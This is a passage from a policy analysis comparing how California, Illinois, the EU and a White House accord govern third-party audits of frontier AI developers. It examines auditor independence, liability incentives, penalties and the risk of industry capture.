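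SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free of control by the companies it would assess. The applicant may charge those companies market-rate fees, as long as the fees do not depend on its findings.

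Developers can choose whether to hire one of these organisations, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405 covers a wider group. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law must join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. They can't audit their own work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register, but registration is not a state endorsement.

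California therefore supervises auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require it, and a developer could comply by choosing an organisation that California has designated, but Illinois neither approves auditors nor requires that California has designated them.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The framework behind it was confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviews were strict. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the president on 9 September asking him to publish the framework.

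On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check those controls and an outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves. It does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". But the accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*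 (2026).

The table compares the terms of each measure.

| Measure | Who writes the standard | Who approves the auditor | Who pays the auditor | Independence required | Legal benefit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Appointed experts, after consultation | No one | Left to the developer | Evaluator from outside the company | Can demonstrate compliance with the Act |
| EU harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | National authorities, where the law requires an auditor | Audited company | No stake in the company | Presumption of compliance |
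| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Each developer | No audit | No audit | No audit | Avoids penalties |
| SB 315 | Each developer | No one | Developer | No financial interest; fee not tied to result | Avoids penalties |
| SB 813 | Mostly existing bodies; the state sets criteria for auditors | California | Assessed company may pay | Free of the company's control; fee not tied to result | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
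| AB 1405 | Existing standards bodies | California registers but does not endorse | Audited company | No conflicting interest; no review of own work | None for the audited company |
| White House accord | The signatories | No one | Left to the company | "Independent", without a definition | None |

### Which path does each measure follow?

Auld and his co-authors describe the paths as ideal types, so real cases can mix them. The placements here are judgments about which path fits each case best.

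| Measure | Closest path | What would change the placing |
|---|---|---|
| EU code and standards | Engage and push | Developers use their own policies to argue that the EU should drop the code |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Lead and inspire | Evidence that developers published their policies mainly to avoid stricter laws |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Engage and push | A later amendment lets certified companies escape lawsuits |
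| White House accord | Oppose and fend off | Congress turns the four commitments into law |

SB 53 is the hardest to classify. It fits the third path because it made existing company policies compulsory. But those policies also gave California a milder alternative to SB 1047, so they may have helped developers avoid an audit requirement. SB 315 is easier to classify because Illinois kept the company frameworks but added a check that developers could not waive.

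The accord could move toward law quickly. According to Crowell & Moring, a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October. If the government uses the accord as a first draft of a law, it will be following the signatories' lead. But officials could instead cite the accord as a reason to do nothing more, in which case the signatories will have forestalled regulation.

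### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) proposes a much larger role for private bodies. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

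Unlike a forest owner, an AI company could not opt out. But it would still choose and pay its regulator, so it could pick the most lenient one.

Clark and Hadfield answer that all the regulators must meet the same public targets, so they would compete on cost and method, not on strictness. That is convincing if failures are frequent enough to count. A government can compare accident rates for two fleets of self-driving cars within a year, but if an AI disaster might happen only once in 50 years, a careless regulator could have a perfect record until then. The EU's biofuel system also set common criteria for competing schemes, but the Commission failed to supervise the schemes after recognising them.

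The small number of developers adds to the problem. If six developers were split evenly among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and could lose half its income by offending one.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would not be liable under tort law (the law on compensating people for harm) when customers misused their models. This protection would not cover an incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where no customer was involved.

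Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to test different approaches. He also argues for overseeing companies instead of individual models, since developers update their models almost weekly. The Illinois audit partly takes this approach. It examines how a company works, but a computing threshold decides which companies it covers.

Liability protection can encourage developers to seek certification, but it can also lead them to choose lenient certifiers. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a $1 billion lawsuit over customer misuse and would lose half of such cases. Its expected cost is $10 million a year, which certification would remove by protecting it from these lawsuits. Meeting a strict certifier's demands costs $8 million a year, while meeting a lenient one's costs $1 million. The developer saves $2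 million a year with the strict certifier and $9 million with the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one. The public is worse off because the developer takes less care and victims cannot claim compensation from it.

Ball accepts that competition could cause a race to the bottom, and he relies on government oversight to prevent it. The government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would put its clients' protection at risk. In the example, the developer would switch to the strict certifier only if there were more than a 70 percent chance that the lenient one would lose its licence that year and its clients would lose their protection. The threat of revocation would be stronger if clients also lost protection for harm that had already happened. Either way, officials would need to detect lenient certifiers early, which accreditors in the sustainability schemes have often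 failed to do.

California considered a similar bargain. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. Under an early version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers removed the presumption, so the enacted law gives developers less reason to seek an audit, but a lenient auditor can't protect them from a lawsuit.

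### Where companies could capture the process

Companies could influence these laws when someone drafts the standard, when a developer chooses its auditor, when the auditor asks for access, and when the state imposes a penalty.

The drafting of standards is least protected from industry influence in the United States. Developers write the frameworks that California, New York and Illinois enforce. Illinois requires them to publish a justification for any material change, which lets critics object but doesn't stop a developer from weakening its rules. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The agency may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but none has a guaranteed vote, as FSC's chambers do.

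A mid-2026 version of the bill gave a state commission a role in writing safety standards, according to *SB 813*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead directs the agency to consider existing standards, including those that AI developers publish. This saves time, but it gives an advantage to companies that already have a finished standard, as Auld and his co-authors predicted would happen with early movers.

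The laws place more safeguards on the choice of auditor but leave the main conflict of interest in place. SB 315 and SB 813 both prohibit linking an auditor's fee to the result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year. None of the American laws requires the pooled fees, random assignment or back-checks that reduced false reports in Gujarat. AB 1405 lets California's agency adopt further independence standards, so the agency might be able to require auditors to rotate without a new law.

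Lawmakers also weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. Earlier versions barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only bars the individuals on an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are taking part in it, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later.

Illinois law gives auditors a right to see what they need, whereas evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have that access only by agreement. But the developer can ban note-taking and keep documents on its premises. It also decides what to redact from the published report, and the state receives the redacted version. The developer must explain each redaction as far as it safely can, but the law does not let the auditor challenge redactions, a right METR has at Anthropic. California's AB 1405 adds a useful protection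 by requiring auditors to report any material gaps in their access.

Auditors may also depend on developers for tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 315 does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether such a gift would disqualify an auditor. SB 813 more directly addresses whether the auditor depends on the company to operate.

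Penalties are the weakest part of the Illinois law. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is less than three hours' sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. If delaying a release cost that company 2 percent of one week's revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million, more than the largest penalty for a single violation.

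Only the attorney general can bring a case for these penalties. Illinois and New York expressly deny members of the public a right to sue under their laws, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's law has no equivalent provision, and it lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Illinois has no specific penalty for an auditor who gives a false pass. California can remove such an auditor from its register, which could end the auditor's business in the state, but someone would first have to discover the false report.
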